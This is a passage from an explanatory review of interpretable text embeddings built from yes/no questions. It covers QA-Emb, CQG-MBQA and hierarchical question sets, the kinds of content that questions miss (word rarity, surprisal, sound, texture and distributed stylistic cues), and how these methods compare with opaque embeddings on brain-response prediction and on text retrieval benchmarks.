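# What natural-language questions miss in text: surface statistics, style and distributed features

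## What does it mean to represent a text by questions, and what can such a representation miss?

A text embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a piece of text so that a program can compare texts or predict something from them. Retrieval systems use embeddings to match queries with documents, and neuroscientists use them to predict how a listener's brain responds to a story. As Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, texts with similar meanings usually get vectors that lie close together.

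Most embeddings now come from neural networks, and their individual entries have no stated meaning. Nobody decided what position 212 should record, so a person who finds the value 0.37 there learns nothing from it. Such a vector is an opaque embedding. In a question-defined representation, every entry is the answer to a plain-language question, usually 1 for yes and 0 for no. For example, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, represent the sentence "A study shows that exercise is good for health" as [1, 0, 1] by asking whether it is about health, whether it is about politics and whether it describes research. The answerer is whatever supplies the answers, whether a language model, a person or a program.

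A readout is a simple model that turns either kind of vector into a prediction. It is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results. In a linear readout over questions, each weight belongs to a question written in English, so a person can check whether the weight makes sense.

Machine-learning researchers also call this design a concept bottleneck model, which first detects human-readable concepts in an input and then predicts a label from those concepts alone. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model that answers fixed questions also forms a concept bottleneck when a rule maps its answers to a decision. Much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of question lists comes from research on these models, often with images.

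### How QA-Emb turns questions into predictions

*Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) presents QA-Emb (question-answering embeddings), the method that Sun, Oda and their colleagues extend. The researchers used it mainly to predict brain activity. Three people listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in an fMRI scanner, which records activity in roughly 100,000 small volumes of each brain. The researchers compressed each recording to 100 numbers per time point and tried to predict those numbers from the preceding ten words.

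They began by using six prompts to have GPT-4 propose questions. In one prompt they asked for 500 varied questions about the meaning of an input, in another they asked for sentence properties that neuroscience suggests might matter, and in another they showed GPT-4 sentences from the stories. The six prompts produced 674 questions in total. Two smaller language models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3 8B, then answered the questions for the ten-word stretches of story, and the researchers averaged the answers over both models and two prompts.

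The researchers then pruned the questions using the elastic net, a form of regression whose penalty drives the weights of useless or redundant inputs to exactly zero. They dropped the questions with zero weight, and the most compact version they describe in full keeps 29. The question with the largest average weight asks whether the sentence expresses skepticism or disbelief. Others ask about dialogue, places, physical sensations or planning, and a few concern form, such as whether the sentence is grammatically complex or contains a conditional clause. None asks how common the words are, how long they are or how they sound, although a question about technical terminology comes close to asking how common they are.

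Finally, ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, fits the readout. In simplified form, for a single target number per text, the whole procedure tries to choose the question list Q that minimises

min over θ of [ Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ · v_Q(xᵢ))² + λ‖θ‖² ]

Here xᵢ is a text, yᵢ the measured response, v_Q(xᵢ) the vector of answers, θ the list of weights and λ the strength of the penalty. (Benara and colleagues print the norms without squares; the squared form is standard ridge regression.)

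This example uses three of the 29 questions and two ten-word texts. Text A is "she grabbed the rope and pulled herself over the wall". Text B is "he said twelve dollars and I said I have nine". The weights are invented.

| Question | Text A | Text B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence include dialogue? | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Does the sentence include numerical information? | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
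| Does the sentence describe a physical action? | 1 | 0 | −0.3 |

The readout predicts −0.3 for A and 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 for B. Suppose the scanner recorded −0.2 and 0.6. Each prediction is off by 0.1, so the squared errors sum to 0.02. The squared weights sum to 0.26, and with λ = 0.1 the penalty adds 0.026, for a total of 0.046. Ridge regression finds the weights that minimize this total, and the search over question lists looks for questions that reduce it further.

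Replacing "grabbed" in text A with the rarer word "clutched" changes none of the three answers, so the prediction stays the same whatever the weights are. If this patch of brain responds to rare words, no readout can predict the change in its response from these answers.

Fitting the weights is easy, but finding the questions is hard because nobody can search all possible yes/no questions in English. Benara and colleagues acknowledge that prompting GPT-4 is a heuristic. QA-Emb does somewhat worse than the best opaque embedding on the brain data, but this may be because the search missed better questions rather than because questions are inherently limited.

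### Gap, residual and floor

The gap is how much better a readout predicts a given target from the opaque embedding than from the question-defined representation. If Perf stands for a score on unseen texts, such as accuracy or correlation, then

gap = Perf(opaque) − Perf(questions)

This subtraction can hide things. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, imagine a representation that records a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it open. Since most words are unambiguous, this representation scores worse than a baseline that simply knows which word it is, and the subtraction comes out negative. Yet it holds exactly what the baseline lacks. Their remedy is to give the readout both vectors at once and see how much the second one adds. With question answers as the baseline, this measures the residual, the predictive signal left in the opaque embedding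 once the answers have been accounted for:

residual = Perf(questions and opaque together) − Perf(questions)

If the questions alone and the embedding alone each reach 80% accuracy, and the two together reach 90%, the gap is zero and the residual is ten percentage points.

Both quantities depend on the readout. With unlimited computing power, a reader could recover a document's topic from either the plain text or an encrypted copy, so the two are equally informative in that sense, but not for practical purposes. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) therefore counts only the information that a stated family of predictors can extract. H_V(Y | W) is the lowest average log loss that readouts in a family V can reach when they predict Y from W. With W as the question answers and Z as the opaque embedding, the residual measured this way is H_V(Y | W) − H_V(Y |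 Z, W). Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, stress that two representations can look different to a rigid predictor and identical to a more flexible one. A gap under a linear readout may therefore shrink or vanish under a neural network.

The floor is the part of the gap that remains no matter how many questions we add. It is meaningful only if we specify the class of questions, the answerer and the readout. For example, the questions might be yes/no questions that an ordinary reader can understand, the answerer a particular language model, and the readout linear.

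Sun and colleagues found that the quality of their embeddings stopped rising at around 3,000 questions, and Oda and colleagues gained only slightly by going from 3,462 questions to 13,914. Both groups took their questions from one kind of prompt, so these results show only what more questions of that kind would add. A different kind of question might still do better.

### Four causes of a gap

The most obvious cause is a missing question. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, call the equivalent problem concept incompleteness, meaning that the chosen concepts fail to capture everything relevant to the task. Sun and colleagues say that QA-Emb's prompts often yield questions too generic to separate similar texts. In their toy example, "Does it live in water?" groups whales with sharks and "Is it a mammal?" groups them with giraffes,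 while a question about echolocation picks out only whales and dolphins. The example slightly overstates the problem, since a readout that uses both generic answers can also single out the whales. Their method shows a language model texts from one cluster alongside similar texts from neighbouring clusters and asks for questions whose answer is yes only for the first group. On a standard set of sentence-similarity tests, this raised the average rank correlation with human judgments from 65.2 with QA-Emb-style questions to 77.6, using the same type of answering model. So a good part of QA-Emb's shortfall on those tests came from its choice of questions.

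Wrong answers are another cause. Benara and colleagues found that language models performed close to chance when asked whether a text is about math research, because they also answered yes for texts from other quantitative fields. If an answerer flips a yes/no answer at random with probability ε, the covariance between that answer and the target shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε, so a 10% error rate reduces it by a fifth. The effect of errors also depends on how the answers are combined. In a benchmark by Skirzyński and colleagues, a model checks Sudoku boards with 27 yes/no concepts, one for each row, column and block, and accepts a board only if all 27 are yes. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the model would reject about 24% of valid boards. QA-Emb instead adds up many answers, so any single mistake matters less.

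A correct answer can also be too coarse. The answer to "Is the text long?" omits most of the information in a word count. *LDIR* (2025), which proposes an embedding built from similarities to sample texts, attributes the size of question lists, often 9,000 to 10,000 entries, to the restriction of each answer to 0 or 1. Many coarse questions can together approximate a fine measurement. For example, a linear readout can estimate length in steps from answers about whether the text exceeds 10 words, 20 words, 30 words and so on. Alternatively, the answerer can report its probability of "yes", though in a faster version of QA-Emb this raised the average correlation with brain responses only from 0.111 to 0.113.

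Some content may be impossible to capture with a usable question, meaning one that a person can understand and the answerer can answer reliably. "Does the weighted sum of these 400 word counts exceed 3.2?" is grammatical, but a reader learns almost nothing from it, and a language model without a program to run would probably get it wrong. There may be no better way to ask about a slight shift in word frequencies or a signal spread over hundreds of weak cues. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts, and argue for inventing new words to cover the difference. If they are right, new words could let us ask about some of the content that seems unaskable today.

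Of these four, only unaskable content could produce a floor. We can write a missing question, replace a weak answerer with a stronger one, and make coarse answers graded or more numerous. However, the floor is defined for a fixed answerer. If that answerer fails on every phrasing of a question, the content is unaskable for it, even if another answerer would succeed.

The causes interact, so a gap can't be divided into four separate contributions that add up to the whole. If a useful question is missing and the answerer couldn't answer it anyway, adding the question or improving the answerer alone gains nothing, but doing both closes the gap. The specificity of the questions also interacts with the coarseness of the answers. When Oda and colleagues required high confidence before recording a yes, their most specific questions were answered "no" for most texts, and broader questions tended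 to do better for the same number of entries. Such effects are hard to separate in natural datasets, so Skirzyński and colleagues generate artificial ones where they can control missing concepts, annotation errors and granularity separately.

A small gap also needs careful interpretation, because an answer's numerical value can carry information beyond what is needed to answer its question. This is called leakage. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concepts in some image classifiers with random strings of letters and still got more than 85% accuracy on a 100-class task. Those models computed concept scores as a linear function of an opaque embedding and then applied a linear readout. Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one, so the readout could work almost as if the concepts weren't there. Rounding scores to yes or no removes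 this equivalence, while graded scores leave more room for leakage. Replacing coarse answers with graded ones can therefore make a gap look smaller than it is. The text systems of Sun and colleagues and of Oda and colleagues also compute their answers from an opaque embedding, but they round them.

So a measured gap, large or small, does not establish what the questions missed. We need to find out which signals in a text an opaque embedding captures but a readable list of questions does not, whether any of them would be missed however good the questions and the answerer became, and whether missing them matters for the safety of systems that people try to understand or monitor through such questions.

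## Which kinds of content are hard to phrase as questions, and why?

A yes/no question works best on a fact that a reader can notice, such as whether a text mentions money. Four kinds of content are hard to phrase this way: quantities, quantities defined only relative to a model or corpus, perceptual form that ordinary language has few words for, and distributed features, which are signals carried by many weak cues together. Each is hard for a different reason, and a fix for one often doesn't help with another.

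### Quantities

The best single question about a news article's average sentence length is probably "Is the average sentence longer than 20 words?", if about half of all articles pass that threshold. But the answer is the same for an article that averages 21 words per sentence and one that averages 45.

If average sentence length follows a bell curve across articles, asking whether an article is above the median preserves 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance. A threshold farther from the median preserves less, about 34% if only the top 10% of articles pass it. Three well-placed thresholds preserve 88% and seven preserve about 97%, provided the answerer can count accurately.

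An opaque embedding can capture a quantity without anyone planning it. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) used brain scans of eight people who listened to 200 sentences. They ran the same sentences through a small language model, Gemma-2-2b, and converted its internal vectors into much longer ones whose entries are mostly zero and often easier to interpret. They then averaged each entry over the sentence's tokens, the pieces the model splits text into, and looked for entries whose averages predicted activity in the brain's language regions.

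The regressions selected two entries most often. One responds to places and scenes, and the other is active on the first token of a sentence. The second entry's average over a sentence is a/T, where a is its value on the first token and T is the number of tokens, so the average falls as T rises. All the sentences had the same number of words, and the model splits rare words into more tokens, so this average is a rough measure of word rarity. The question "Does the sentence contain rare words?" would recover part of the signal, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish one rare word from four.

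### Quantities that depend on a model or corpus

Unlike the number of words in a sentence, a word's rarity can only be measured relative to a chosen corpus. For example, "tort" is common in court opinions but rare in reports on sports matches.

Surprisal depends even more on such a choice. It is the negative log probability that a language model gives a word in context. After "she locked the door with the", a model might give "key" a probability of 1/2 (a surprisal of 1 bit) and "spoon" a probability of 1/16,384 (14 bits). Another model would give different numbers, and neither set would be wrong.

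Surprisal, which measures how improbable a language model finds a word, is hard to phrase as a question. The best question is something like "Does the sentence contain a word that most readers would not expect?" This loses the amount of surprise and replaces the model's probabilities with the answerer's idea of a typical reader. Naming the model in the question would settle the definition, but the answerer can't reproduce another model's arithmetic by reading the sentence. Even when the answerer is that model, its yes or no may not match the probabilities it gave to the words. A program with access to those probabilities can compute surprisal in one pass.

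Lepori and colleagues found places in the brain where this loss would be large. They gave their readout the average surprisal of each sentence as a separate input. In spots that respond strongly to hard-to-process sentences, the language model's other features added no significant accuracy beyond surprisal. This is partly expected, because the researchers chose those spots for a response pattern that earlier work had tied to word frequency and surprisal. But the middle frontal gyrus, one of the language regions they chose in a different way, also showed no significant gain over surprisal. Features about content clearly improved accuracy in temporal lobe regions. In two other datasets, the middle frontal gyrus again showed the smallest gain. Even good questions about people, places and emotions would probably do poorly there.

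### Sound and texture

Linguists use the term codability for how easily speakers can put something into words. *Culture shapes how we describe facial expressions* treats it as a matter of degree and cites the linguist Charles Hockett's remark that languages differ less in what can be said in them than in what is easy to say.

Majid, Roberts and colleagues (2018), in *The differential coding of perception in the world's languages*, measured codability by asking 313 speakers of 20 languages to name colours, shapes, sounds, surfaces, tastes and smells. Their score is the chance that two randomly chosen speakers of a language give the same description:

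D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the number of descriptions and nᵢ is how many speakers gave description i. If eight of ten speakers call a surface "rough" and two call it "bumpy", D = (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9) ≈ 0.64. A low score suggests that questions will work poorly, since speakers who don't agree on a word will probably not agree on whether it applies.

English scored high for colour, shape and sound and low for touch, taste and smell, but the 20 languages tested produced 13 different rankings. In Umpila, an Australian language, smell was the easiest to name and shape the hardest, while Malay showed the reverse. A shortage of words therefore depends partly on the language and its speakers, and new vocabulary could reduce it. We can learn little about rhythm or sound patterning in prose from the high English score for sound, because the test sounds varied only in pitch, loudness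 and tempo.

Tennyson's phrase "murmuring of innumerable bees" is an example of such patterning. If a question asks "Does the line repeat soft, humming consonants?", the answer "yes" leaves out which consonants they are, how densely they occur and where the stresses fall. Sound can also carry information about meaning. Winter, Sóskuthy and colleagues (2022) found in *Trilled /r/ is associated with roughness* that words for roughness are especially likely to contain a trilled r across a large and diverse sample of spoken languages.

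Researchers who need phonetic form usually compute it. *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Explain and Enhance the Brain Encoding Performance* (Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues, 2025) used a pronouncing dictionary to convert a podcast transcript into 39 kinds of speech sound, then counted each kind in half-second windows. The study also had GPT-4 answer 56 yes/no questions about meaning, and computed other features from the audio and the grammar. In electrode recordings from nine epilepsy patients who heard the podcast, every family of features explained some activity that the other families did not. However, the patients heard real speech, whereas an embedding of written text can pick up sound only indirectly, such as through spelling, so sound may give it a smaller advantage over questions.

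Visual texture poses the same problem in images. *Describing Textures in the Wild* (2013) organised its 5,640 images around just 47 English texture words. The answer to "Is the surface wrinkled?" is yes for photographs of elephant skin, a walnut and an unironed shirt, even though their wrinkles differ in scale, depth and regularity. Longer descriptions help, but *Describing Textures using Natural Language* (Wu, Timm and Maji, 2020) found that models of the time missed combinations such as the colour of the dots on a surface.

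Image networks can get a lot of information from this poorly named content. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard image network, did so only 22.1% of the time. The researchers also report that a network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of a cat, had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary test photographs.

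Later work has weakened the claim that such networks prefer texture to shape:

- *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) traces much of the preference to training, and reports that adding blur, noise and colour distortion to the training images substantially reduces it.
- Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information at a time. ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away much of the texture, but only 28% when they shuffled small squares of the image and so broke up local shapes. People kept 76% under the same shuffling.
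- Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the original mixed images are hard to read. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, people scored 0.73 when identifying the shapes in them and 0.29 when identifying the textures. With cleaner images the scores rose to 0.98 and 0.80.

It isn't settled whether standard networks favour texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) again finds that they do, using a similar test with mixed images. But a network can benefit from texture without preferring it. Burgert and colleagues tested networks trained on aerial and satellite images, where classes such as fields and residential areas look like repeating patterns, and found that removing texture substantially reduced performance on every dataset. A question list for classifying such images would need good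 texture questions even if standard networks don't favour texture.

The wording of a question can also change which cues an answerer uses. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that prompts can make models that take both images and text rely more on shape or more on texture, but rarely override the models' default preference completely.

People can see texture, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image datasets also contain patterns that predict the label well and are incomprehensible to people. They also argue that tiny changes to an image can reverse these patterns. They built a training set in which only these patterns predicted the labels, and networks trained on it still did better than chance on ordinary images. The best available question about such a pattern would be "Does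 the image contain the pattern that this network associates with dogs?", and a person can't check the answer by looking at the image.

Researchers disagree about how alien these patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are entangled with patterns people recognise, and so may be more interpretable than they appear. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some of the tiny changes that fool a network exploit blind spots in that particular network and involve no predictive pattern. A list of questions therefore loses nothing by missing those changes.

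### Signals spread over many weak cues

Distributed features are hard to phrase as questions because they involve many cues, even though each cue may be easy to ask about. An author's style and the traces of how a dataset was collected may both be distributed features.

Suppose we want to tell translated English (class A) from English written directly (class B), with equally many texts of each, and that the two differ in many small habits, such as a particular connective, an uncontracted "do not" or a comma in a certain position. In this invented example, each habit appears in 52% of A texts and 48% of B texts, independently of the others.

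The best rule is to count the cues present and choose A if more than half of them are. With n cues, the count in an A text averages 0.52n, and its standard deviation is √(n × 0.52 × 0.48), or about 0.5√n. The halfway mark lies 0.02n below the average. In units of the standard deviation, that margin is

0.02n / 0.5√n = 0.04√n

The accuracy is then about Φ(0.04√n), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. By symmetry, the accuracy is the same for B texts.

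- With one cue, the accuracy is exactly 52%.
- With 29 cues, the margin is 0.04 × 5.39 ≈ 0.22, and the accuracy is about 59%.
- With 1,000 cues, the margin is 0.04 × 31.6 ≈ 1.26, and the accuracy is about 90%.

The margin grows because the difference between the classes increases in proportion to n, while the random variation grows only with √n. One cue that is present multiplies the odds of A by 0.52/0.48, or only about 1.08. But a typical A text has 520 cues present and 480 absent, a surplus of 40, and multiplying by the unrounded ratio 40 times gives odds of about 25 to 1.

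Someone who tests the questions individually would probably discard nearly all of them. Each answer has a correlation of 0.04 with the class, so it explains 0.16% of the variance. With 100 training texts per class, chance alone makes the difference between the two observed percentages vary by about 7 points, more than the true difference of 4 points. At the usual 5% significance level, only about 9% of the useful questions would pass, compared with 5% of the useless ones.

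Such filtering lowers accuracy. Suppose a readout is fitted to those 200 texts and weights all 1,000 cues equally, each in the direction it leaned there. It gets some directions wrong but still classifies about 71% of new texts correctly. Using only the cues that passed the significance test, it reaches about 63%.

In practice, useful cues are also mixed with useless ones, and nobody knows beforehand which are which. *Feature selection by Higher Criticism thresholding* (2008) studies this situation with a model in which useful features are rare and individually weak. Moryoussef and Kipnis (2026) extend the model to many classes in *Multiclass Classification with Rare Useful Features*. They assume that a fraction p^(−β) of the p features are useful, with β between 1/2 and 1, so 10,000 features would include between 1 and 100 useful ones.

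They prove that a sharp boundary emerges as p grows. If the signals are too weak for their rarity, no classifier does better than chance. If the signals are stronger than that, a simple method approaches perfect accuracy. It tests each feature separately, finds the cutoff at which the number of small p-values most exceeds what chance would produce, and keeps every feature below it. So testing questions one at a time can work if the cutoff is generous enough. When the signals are too weak, an embedding trained on the same examples would fail as well. An embedding that succeeds there probably does so because it was trained on much more text.

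Both calculations assume that the cues are independent within a class, which is optimistic for language. A long text will contain more of nearly every habit, whether or not it is a translation. The count then varies for a reason unrelated to the class, and adding cues doesn't average that variation away. If every pair of cues has correlation ρ within a class, n cues are worth only about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

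independent ones. This formula gives the following approximate accuracies.

| Cues | Independent | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| 29 | 59% | 58% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 65% | 55% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 65% | 55% |

A correlation of 0.01 between any two cues is too small to notice, but it makes 1,000 cues only about as informative as 91 independent ones. How much information is lost depends on the direction of the shared variation. If half the cues were more common in translations and half were less common, a readout would add the first half and subtract the second, which would largely cancel the effect of text length. A readout that also received the text length could correct for it directly.

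The best single question for a distributed feature is usually the target itself, here "Is this text a translation?" But a yes gives the reader no reasons to check, and the answerer has to weigh hundreds of faint cues in one judgment. Asking about all 1,000 habits separately keeps most of the accuracy if the answers are good. For example, if a random 10% of the answers are wrong, the accuracy with independent cues falls from 90% to about 84%. Each question is readable, but the explanation for any one text is a surplus of about 40 habits out of 1,000, and no small group of them accounts for the result.

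## How far do question sets fall short of opaque embeddings in experiments?

### Brain scans

In Benara and colleagues' brain-scan experiment, questions came close to the best opaque embedding. For each listener, the researchers fitted the readout on 79 or 82 stories and tested it on two others, which gave 639 time points. They correlated the predicted and recorded responses in each small volume of the brain and averaged the results. QA-Emb, the question-based embedding, averaged 0.116. Even a very good model would score low on this measure, because scanner recordings are noisy and large parts of the brain respond only weakly to a story's content.

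QA-Emb beat Eng1000, an older interpretable vector, by 26%. Each of Eng1000's 985 entries records how often a word occurs near one particular other word. QA-Emb also beat BERT, an early opaque language model, by 5%, but it did 7% worse than the best LLaMA embedding, which the researchers picked by trying five layers from each of three LLaMA models. These percentages imply correlations of about 0.110 for BERT and 0.125 for LLaMA, so the gap is about 0.009. (The paper's table gives slightly different averages, 0.114 for QA-Emb and 0.097 for Eng1000, which would make the advantage over Eng1000 about 18%.)

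The experiment used three listeners and two test stories, so a gap that small could easily change in a new sample. Even in this sample, the pattern of differences from BERT across the brain varied between listeners.

The result for the 29-question version comes from a single listener. Its 29 readable questions reached a correlation of 0.122, slightly above the 0.118 for Eng1000, a vector more than 30 times as long. QA-Emb reached 0.136 for the same listener without such heavy pruning, so cutting the list to 29 questions lowered the correlation by about a tenth.

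### Can 35 questions beat a language model?

In *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025) report that questions can do better than opaque embeddings. Their team overlaps with the QA-Emb team and used a similar method. They started with 606 questions and kept 35 that were individually predictive and different from one another. The resulting model, QA-35, averaged 0.097 on the three original listeners, 13.9% above Eng1000. Eng1000 therefore scored about 0.085 in this study but 0.097 in the earlier one, so we can't compare raw scores between the two papers.

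The researchers then added five listeners who had played no part in choosing the questions. Across the listeners, QA-35 beat the LLaMA embedding by an average of 12.0% when both used all the training data. With only five training stories, or about 75 minutes of scanning, QA-35 beat the best alternative by 43%.

A reviewer in *Open reviews* (2026) likes the study and generally believes its results, but doubts that QA-35 is better than LLaMA. The average over listeners hides differences between them. In the individual brain maps, LLaMA clearly does better for one of the original three listeners. QA-35 leads for the other two, but one of those leads disappears when the analysis covers all the brain volumes instead of a 100-number summary of them.

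The 100-number summary may favour a short list of questions, because it discards some of the variation in the responses and a wide embedding may be better at predicting the discarded part. The reviewer asks how much of the variation the summary keeps and suggests refitting the models on the uncompressed data.

LLaMA also received only ten words of context, to match what the answerers saw. The reviewer calls this a handicap, though probably not a large one. The test recordings were averages over five or ten hearings of the same story, which could weaken responses to novelty and so favour a model less sensitive to context. The reviewer isn't sure which way this would shift the result.

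The most important missing control is a 35-dimensional version of LLaMA. Estimating many weights from little data is costly whether or not the inputs are readable. In ordinary regression without a penalty, fitting p weights to n independent time points increases the error on new data by about

p / (n − p − 1)

times the noise variance. At one scan every two seconds, 75 minutes gives 2,250 time points. For 35 inputs the added error is then about 1.6% of the noise variance, and for 1,000 inputs it is about 80%. Ridge regression reduces this cost but doesn't remove it. (The real models also include time-lagged copies of each input, which raises both figures.) So a 43% advantage with five stories is roughly what we might see if 35 good numbers of any kind were competing with a much wider vector.

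The reviewer suggests applying the same selection procedure to LLaMA's vector and keeping 35 of its dimensions. If that version matched QA-35 on small samples, QA-35's performance there would be explained by its number of dimensions rather than their readability. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) centrally claims that a few directions in a language model's vectors capture the linear match with brain activity, so this control now seems more urgent.

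The reviewer understands that the researchers chose the 35 questions using the full training set, then reused them in the small-sample comparison with five stories. If so, the choice of questions had already benefited from many hours of additional recordings. The percentages also exaggerate a small difference between the five-story correlations, which the reviewer reads off the graph as roughly 0.015 and 0.025.

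### Evidence from other recordings

Singh and colleagues also tested QA-35 on recordings from 1,268 electrodes in nine people who listened to a 30-minute podcast. The version they tested also included features of the sound, and it roughly matched an embedding from GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, at many time lags. In their introduction, they make the stronger claim that the questions outperformed opaque models on both scanner and electrode data, and Microsoft repeats this on its page about the project. According to the reviewer in *Open reviews*, the questions alone were among the weakest models, along with simple grammatical features and single-word embeddings.

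The reviewer suspects that electrodes give a cleaner signal than scanners. If so, question sets may nearly match embeddings on brain scans partly because a slow, noisy measurement can hide the advantage of a richer representation, which a better measurement reveals. But the electrode comparison also has a weakness, because the researchers had chosen the 35 questions to predict scanner data.

*SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) has since used the answers that Singh and colleagues released. In that study, four language models rated each content word in a story from 0 to 6 on 65 properties, such as colour, movement and pleasantness. The models rated each word in context, so "knife" could get different ratings in a sentence about cooking and one about an injury. Kolling's group then predicted the brain responses of seven listeners from the same public collection of recordings, training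 on nine stories and testing on one.

Across the whole brain, the ratings and the 35 questions predicted activity about equally well. The ratings did significantly better in the angular gyrus, a region that neuroscientists associate with combining word meanings. When Kolling and colleagues separated what each representation explained on its own, the ratings also had a significant advantage in the lateral temporal cortex. So the 35 questions missed some predictive content that is quite easy to put into words.

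The group also found that LLaMA-2 7B's contextual embeddings predicted brain activity better than the ratings did. Since the ratings roughly matched the 35 questions, this suggests that the embeddings would beat the questions too. The evidence is indirect and comes from far less training data than Singh and colleagues used for their main result. But the formula above suggests that having little training data should favor the shorter list, and the opaque embedding still beat the 65 ratings.

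Singh and colleagues asked researchers how important each of the 35 questions would be for predicting brain responses, and got 12 replies. The question "Does the input include technical or specialized terminology?" was considerably more predictive than the respondents expected, with complex patterns in the frontal lobe near Broca's area, a classic language region. Singh and colleagues attribute the surprise to how abstract the question is. Another possibility is that the answer partly tracks how rare the words are, which the other questions may miss. If so, a direct measure of rarity or surprisal might predict brain responses better.

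### General text tasks

Brain prediction is an unusual use of embeddings. Sun and colleagues tested their question-based system, CQG-MBQA, on three standard tasks. Sentence similarity measures how well the similarity of two vectors matches human judgments. Clustering measures how well groups of nearby vectors match known categories. Retrieval measures how highly a system ranks the right documents for a query. CQG-MBQA compares two texts by cosine similarity, without fitting a weight for each question. The score depends on how many "yes" answers the two texts share relative to how many each has.

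The table gives average scores out of 100, including results that Oda and colleagues later got with their hierarchy of questions. The retrieval column covers the six datasets that both groups used.

| Representation | Similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnglE (opaque) | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |
| OpenAI ada-002 (opaque) | 82.3 | 43.1 | 58.0 |
| Newer Sentence-BERT (opaque) | 80.0 | 38.9 | 48.3 |
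| BERT (opaque) | 54.8 | 28.3 | 11.3 |
| CQG-MBQA, 9,614 questions | 77.6 | 35.5 | 30.0 |
| Hierarchy, 861 questions | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| Hierarchy, 3,462 questions | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| Hierarchy, 13,914 questions | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |

Whether question sets are competitive depends heavily on which opaque embedding they are compared with. CQG-MBQA beats plain BERT on every task, but nearly every other method does too. This also makes QA-Emb's 5% win over BERT on the brain data less impressive. CQG-MBQA gets about 90% of AnglE's score on similarity, 84% on clustering and only 53% on retrieval.

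Much of the retrieval gap probably arises because question sets lose exact words. BM25 ranks documents by the query words they contain, giving rare words more weight, and has no learned representation of meaning. It averages 43.2 on the same six datasets, more than 11 points above every question set in the table. On SciFact, where the task is to find scientific abstracts that bear on a claim, a simple record of which word pieces occur in a text scores 47.4, compared with 32.8 for CQG-MBQA. A claim about a particular protein is hard to match to the right abstract if no question mentions that protein.

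This part of the gap is not evidence that the missing content can't be put into questions. "Does the text mention this protein?" would work, but a general-purpose list would need a huge number of questions like it. The pattern also reverses on ArguAna, where the task is to find the best counterargument to an argument, and the largest hierarchy scores 55.0 while BM25 scores 49.3.

The effect of adding questions also depends on the task. When Oda and colleagues increased the number of questions from 861 to 3,462, scores rose by 4.5 points for similarity, 4.3 for clustering and 10.6 for retrieval. Another fourfold increase, to 13,914, added only 0.5 points for similarity and 1.1 for clustering, but 4.3 for retrieval. If every further fourfold increase brought the same fraction of the previous gain, retrieval would level off at about 35, still more than 20 points behind AnglE. This estimate is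 rough because it rests on only two increases, and the questions became more specific as well as more numerous.

At this scale, implementation details matter about as much as the number of questions. Oda and colleagues' 3,462 questions scored higher on similarity than Sun and colleagues' 9,614. When Oda and colleagues rebuilt CQG-MBQA with 16,419 questions, its similarity score rose from 77.6 to 79.3. That 1.7-point gain is much larger than the half-point gain from quadrupling the list.

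The longer lists are also hard to read. In CQG-MBQA, two sentences in the similarity tests share an average of 449 "yes" answers, and a reader would have to look at all of them to fully understand why the system rates the sentences as similar. So the systems that perform closest to opaque embeddings lose some of the readability that was the reason for using questions.

### Leakage

CQG-MBQA computes its answers to the questions from an opaque embedding, so its scores are not a true comparison between questions and an opaque embedding. Sun and colleagues did this to save money. They estimated that having GPT-4o-mini answer 10,000 questions about the 8.8 million articles in one retrieval collection would cost about $245,000, whereas their alternative costs about $41.

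The system first uses AnglE to turn the text into a vector of 1,024 numbers. For each question, a small neural network takes this vector as input and outputs a probability of "yes", which the system rounds to 1 or 0. The researchers trained these networks on answers that GPT-4o-mini gave for about 1,000 texts per question. Oda and colleagues use the same design and AnglE model, with about 100 texts per question.

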